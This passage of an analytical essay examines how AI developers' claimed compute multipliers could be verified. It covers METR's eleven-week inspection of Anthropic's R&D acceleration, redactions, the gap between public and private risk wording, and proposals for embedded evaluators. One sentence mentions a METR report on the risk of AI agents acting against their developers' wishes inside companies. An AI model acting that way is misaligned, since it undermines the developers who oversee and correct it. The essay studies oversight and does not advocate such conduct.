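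This limit soon becomes outdated because the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It also doesn't establish a minimum for how much a company used, because companies run experiments and serve customers on the same kinds of processors. Financial figures have similar problems. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) converts OpenAI's spending into FLOP and states that this "involves guesswork" about processors, utilization and prices, but that the result should be roughly accurate.

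Developers sometimes provide a limit themselves. If one of Anthropic's models that used less than 10²⁶ FLOP had an effective compute of 10²⁷, its multiplier would be above 10. It is unclear how far above, because 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic added that many of the models had used far less.

Capability indices offer another kind of check. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of six each year, with a range from 1 to 50. Meta's claim covers about a year and lies inside that range, but so would a claim of twofold or thirtyfold progress. Only something like a several-hundredfold gain in a year would look clearly inconsistent with the estimate.

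| Evidence about a model with an effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP | Multipliers still possible |
|---|---|
| Count of processors, as above | 2.9 or more |
| Developer's statement that it used less than 10²⁶ FLOP | more than 10 |
| Price and speed, assuming 60 to 120 tokens per parameter | 3.3 to 26 |
| Capability index, with a baseline one year old | about 1 to 50 |
| Loss series without compute figures | any |

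Combining the developer's statement with the price estimate would leave a range from 10 to 26, which is narrow enough to be useful. But that range depends on the assumed number of tokens and on the developer's statement being true. It also depends on the effective compute figure of 10²⁷, which outsiders cannot calculate without the baseline's curve.

Trends in an index are also hard to interpret. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew a chart of AECI scores from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). dprkay thinks METR is right that Anthropic's progress is now about twice as fast as before, but suspects the speed-up was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026. One version of the chart shows a sudden jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The jump could come from a bigger training run,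 and the steeper slope from recipes that improve faster.

nostalgebraist raises a further possibility, that Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025 is the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made in 2024. Pretraining multipliers would then explain little of it. The scores are consistent with several of these accounts.

### Running the recipes again

Outsiders could in principle measure the multiplier themselves. To confirm a multiplier of 10 for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, they would have to train the old recipe with 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as much compute as the model used. On processors that achieve 40% of a peak 10¹⁵ operations per second, this would take nearly 700 million processor-hours, or about $1.4 billion at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

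Small runs are affordable, but the largest ones Patel and Han used to compare open recipes and datasets took only 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Meta reports about as large a gain from nine months of work as Patel and Han found from six years of improvements in public data. Meta's claim may be correct, since Maverick could have been a weak starting point and private data may have improved faster than public data.

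Meta's own evidence also came from small models. If the company published both recipes, the training data and the results, a university could probably repeat enough of the runs to confirm the multiplier at that scale. Outsiders cannot do this because Meta keeps the necessary information secret. The cost of frontier training only prevents them from checking whether the gain holds in large models.

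### What secrecy protects

The blog post *Compute Multipliers* (2023) illustrates how much efficiency gains can be worth. A company with 4,000 processors at $25,000 each has spent $100 million on them, so a 5% gain in efficiency is worth about $5 million. For a company with 100,000 processors at the same price, the same gain would be worth $125 million. A company can use the gain to buy fewer processors, finish training sooner or train a better model.

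According to the post, Amodei counts Anthropic's compute multipliers among its most valuable secrets and mentioned them in interviews when discussing information security. A competitor who learns how to double its efficiency gets much the same benefit as adding computing power, almost for free and without having to buy hardware, find electricity and wait.

A developer that publishes only a multiplier, such as "ten times", reveals to competitors that a large gain is possible, but not where to look for it. Publishing the training runs behind the figure would also show them how quickly the loss falls with compute and which changes are worth copying. A company that wants credit for its progress without helping its rivals will therefore tend to publish the multiplier without the evidence needed to check it.

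Even loss figures are sensitive. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent. When METR examined Anthropic's progress using internal evidence, Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

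Secrecy is poor evidence that a company's claim is false, because a company that has found a tenfold gain has more to protect than one that has found a twofold gain and exaggerated it.

### Reasons to claim more or less

Meta had good reasons to want an impressive figure in April 2026. Critics had alleged that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers. Meta had since reorganized its AI work, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, and offered some recruits pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*. A large gain over the previous model would reassure investors that the money was well spent and researchers that Meta was again a good place to work. None of this shows that Meta inflated its claim. A company can also get a large multiplier honestly by using a poor earlier model as the baseline.

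When crossing a threshold brings obligations, a company may prefer a lower estimate of effective compute. Under Anthropic's old fourfold trigger, a rise from 3 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have required a full round of tests, because it is a 4.3-fold increase. Lowering the second figure by 10% would have made the increase 3.9-fold, which is below the trigger. A slightly different test set or fitted curve could easily change the estimate by that much, so the company wouldn't have had to falsify anything.

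When a law limits physical compute, by contrast, a company can stay below the threshold and please investors with the same low figure, because reporting less physical compute for the same model makes its recipe look more efficient. The rules leave some room to report less. Epoch AI notes that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute for synthetic data, distillation and reinforcement learning, which regulators' totals often leave out.

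Proposals to slow AI development would make the incentive stronger. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the compute that companies use to make models more capable. It assumes that companies may relabel their work to avoid the limit, and it favors counting too many activities over counting too few.

Anthropic's disclosure doesn't clearly fit either pattern. Low compute figures make the company look efficient, but Anthropic has also recommended a lower legal threshold, which would cover more models like its own.

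The true multiplier also matters for enforcing an international agreement. backslashN worries that if frontier models need so little compute, clusters too small for inspectors to monitor could soon train dangerous ones. Nesov replies that the risk depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, though both inputs are guesses.

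### What the developer doesn't know

A developer has the recipes and the data, but it rarely uses an old recipe to train a model at full size. In Davidson's invented example, a company estimates that its 2025 recipe would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match its 2026 model. To measure this directly, the company would have to use ten times as much compute as it used for its old flagship, and the resulting model would be no better than the one it already has.

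The estimated multiplier is 3.3. Suppose the company knows the old recipe's loss accurately at 10²¹ FLOP, but knows only that the curve's exponent is between 0.095 and 0.105. Matching the 2026 model with the old recipe would then take between 5.8 × 10²⁵ and 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the multiplier could be anything from 1.9 to 6.1. If the company can also use its old flagship as a point on the curve at 10²⁵ FLOP, the range narrows to 3.0–3.8.

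That works only if the flagship followed the old recipe throughout and was not overtrained. Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic both keep pretraining their existing models. If so, many of their released models would lie off the best curve.

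## What inspectors with inside access could check

A developer's records contain most of the information outsiders lack, including each model's physical compute and the results of small training runs. METR examined such records at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic had invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up came from AI doing the company's research.

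### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work lasted from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data, which included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

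METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this date puts unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Using this date also reduces a problem with OpenAI's loss chart, where a shorter wait between training and release could look like faster progress.

Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

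METR relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. That pressure will remain as long as companies choose their own inspectors.

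### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main evidence inspectors could publish is the AECI, Anthropic's index of results on many benchmarks. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

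The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The index alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a barely noticeable speed-up from a near tripling.

METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, 1.9 is too high an estimate of the speed-up.

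Mowshowitz notes that including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that the large Mythos models caused a single jump, after which progress continued at its old pace. The newer internal models make a lasting change more plausible.

All of these figures measure how fast capability is growing. Converting them into growth in the compute multiplier requires two more numbers, which Anthropic could estimate from its own models: how many points ten times the compute adds, and how fast physical compute is growing. dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 AECI points a year. If ten times the compute adds 9 points, as the Llama models suggest, effective compute is growing about 1,700-fold a year. If it adds 15 points, a value chosen only for illustration, effective compute is growing about 86-fold a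 year. Dividing by the annual growth in physical compute would then give the growth in the multiplier.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Outsiders could not have ruled out that cause from public information, because their estimates of Claude's training compute had been so far off. The extra progress must have come from better recipes, more effective post-training, longer reasoning or some other change in how Anthropic builds and runs its models.

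### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress are presumably the closest thing in METR's evidence to a compute multiplier. METR found some redactions difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. In one interview that dprkay quotes, a researcher's favored interpretation appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

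Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other AI developers. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it. The argument is stronger for descriptions of methods and bottlenecks than for a single growth rate, from which competitors would learn that a gain is possible but not how to achieve it.

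Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but seeing the hidden evidence did not reduce METR's uncertainty much. After seeing everything, the team still considered anything from 1.3 to 3 unsurprising, a range nearly as wide as the one from the index alone. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it.

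Redactions do not always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. But that exercise concerned the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes inside the companies, which is much less commercially sensitive than how fast training recipes improve.

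### The gap between Anthropic's public and private wording

In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

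Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was "less than two", which would also fit a figure of 1.3, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The wording matters because a doubled pace of progress is a danger threshold in Anthropic's policy, and nobody can measure the pace precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

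METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, but judged Anthropic's evidence too weak to show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. It had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, a mistake that someone who saw only a summary of the results could not have found.

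By November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Whether it has depends partly on the comparison period. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 and warned that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before the speed-up. An acceleration of 1.9 would be smaller if measured against a faster earlier period.

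### From faster capabilities to faster multipliers

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. Cotra argues that if software alone has doubled the pace of capability growth, compute multipliers must be growing more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

An example in Anthropic's policy shows why. In it, doubling the pace raises yearly growth in effective compute from 9-fold to 81-fold. If physical compute still grows only threefold, multipliers have to supply the remaining factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), which is three years of the old threefold gains in one year. With the growth factors from version 2.2 of the policy (4.2 for compute and 8.4 for everything else), the same calculation gives 2.7 years of gains in one year, also within Cotra's range.

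More generally, if capability grows a times as fast as before while compute grows at its old rate, multipliers grow

a + (a − 1) × g_C/g_M

times as fast, where g_C and g_M are the earlier logarithmic growth rates of compute and of multipliers. The next table applies this to METR's estimates, assuming that both used to grow threefold a year.

| Pace of capability growth (old pace = 1) | Pace of multiplier growth (old pace = 1) | Yearly growth in the multiplier |
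|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.7-fold |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 7.2-fold |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 22-fold |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 195-fold |

The estimates of 1.4 and 1.9 come from the same index, but the multipliers they imply differ by a factor of three after one year. The calculation also assumes that an AECI point corresponds to the same amount of compute everywhere on the scale. These multipliers include gains from post-training and longer reasoning, so they cannot be compared with results from small pretraining runs.

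Cotra then estimates how much AI must be helping researchers. Finding new multipliers takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so a pace two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labor. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the required increase in labor at about tenfold, though this estimate is very uncertain.

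Cotra notes that this is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average at their own work. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. An employee who feels 12 times faster at writing code may also still have to wait for a training run to finish.

### Disagreements about the cause

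METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Hiring may be one of them. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, as dprkay notes, and one thought it was the biggest factor. METR also found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

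Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that 80% gives AI too much credit. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but this does not rule out faster growth in the compute used for research. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them K times as much compute to test their ideas. Progress is then K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast, and the extra compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If METR's 80% is split the same way, 44 percentage points come from AI and 36 from research compute.

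Tadepalli's argument also lowers Cotra's estimate of how much AI is helping. If multipliers are growing 2.75 times as fast, Greenblatt's formula implies about 6.3 times as much labor if research compute has not increased beyond its old trend, but only 2.75 times as much if compute has increased in proportion to labor.

The weak point in Tadepalli's split is its assumption about how much research compute Anthropic added. Anthropic's experiments compete for processors with the training of large models and with paying customers, and if it added less than Tadepalli assumes, AI accounts for more of the gain. The split also depends on what it means to credit AI. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made ideas so easy to try, the whole gain would disappear without AI, and METR's 80% could be right. But Tadepalli's split is more useful to a regulator deciding whether to limit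 research compute, because it shows how much of the progress depends on something the regulator could restrict.

nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is needed to explain the change at all, and suspects that Anthropic is getting the gain from reasoning models that OpenAI got in 2024. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the reasoning one, progress at the frontier should now be about four times as fast as the original trend. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's change in 2024, because the agents of that time were not good enough.

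This account fits METR's lower figure for all developers. A comparison period that includes OpenAI's faster progress after 2024 has a higher starting pace, so the later increase looks smaller. The account also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It explains less well why METR, having seen separate data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, attributes most of today's acceleration to AI. Acceleration figures for each stage of training would provide the most direct test, but METR's public text doesn't include them. If pretraining multipliers also began growing faster in late 2025, reinforcement learning could not be the whole explanation.

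dprkay raises a question that even a few compute figures could answer. Claude Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7 that dprkay finds it hard not to see a jump. If Mythos lay on the normal trend for training compute and Opus 4.7 well below it, the jump would reflect the size of the training runs. If the two models had used similar amounts of compute, a better recipe would be the likelier cause.

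### What evaluators inside a company could test

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to its internal risk-assessment teams'. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the company's published measurements. In principle they could see everything a compute multiplier depends on (the baseline, the yardstick, the scale of the comparison and the data from the runs). Having several organizations present would also make it harder for Anthropic to quietly drop one over an unwelcome finding.

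However, a risk-assessment team may not see the results of experiments with new recipes, so the agreement would have to mention them explicitly. It would also have to limit the company's right to decline requests. Mowshowitz repeats a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would remove the company's veto, but Anthropic would lose control over who reads its most valuable secrets. Embedded evaluators are a smaller risk, but each of them could still leak something or later work for a competitor.

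Besides reading records, evaluators could ask the company to measure the loss of its old and new pretrained models on recent text that the evaluators supply. This would show whether the company's own test set makes the new model look better than it is. For a model with 300 billion active parameters, processing ten million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which costs less than $10 at the prices assumed earlier ($2 an hour for a processor that achieves 40% of 10¹⁵ operations per second).

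Evaluators could check the multiplier itself by choosing a few training runs for the company to repeat. Training each recipe three times at each of 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, with different random starting points, and once at 10²³ FLOP would cost about $370,000 at the same prices, no more than a small research project. Evaluators could tune the baseline as carefully as the new recipe and ignore the results that had led the company to select its changes. The old flagship model would provide another baseline result at much higher compute, if the company trained it with the baseline recipe and did not overtrain it. This test would provide much stronger evidence than an interview.

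### What companies could publish

Of the measures Kaplan proposes, the capability index is the most relevant to effective compute because it would include the effects of post-training. It would not provide a baseline or compute figures, so a larger training run could still explain a rising score. Anthropic already calculates such an index and has published scores for three unreleased models, so continuing would have little downside beyond showing competitors how far ahead it is. The index will need new tests, though, because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, according to METR.

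One of Anthropic's own development measurements, its allocation of compute, is directly relevant to Tadepalli's argument if the figures separate experiments from the training of large models and cover more than one date. Totals in FLOP, unlike percentages, would also help outsiders estimate multipliers. Either kind of figure would give competitors some idea of Anthropic's research priorities. Outside verification matters here because the check that Anthropic dropped during METR's visit also concerned how it allocates compute.

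Davidson requests a comparison of the old and new recipes at last year's compute. This comes closest to filling the main gap because it would provide a baseline, a scale and a multiplier together. If last year's flagship used 10²⁵ FLOP, the extra run would cost about $14 million at the prices above, and a company could save most of that by estimating the result from smaller runs.

Secrecy is the greater obstacle, because Anthropic would not let METR describe certain things, including estimates of algorithmic progress. As a compromise, evaluators could confirm a range, such as a multiplier between 2 and 4, along with the year of the baseline recipe, the kind of test and the amount of compute. Competitors would learn roughly how large the gain was, but not which changes had produced it. The public would still have to trust the evaluators, but a second team with the same access could repeat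 the measurement to check the range.
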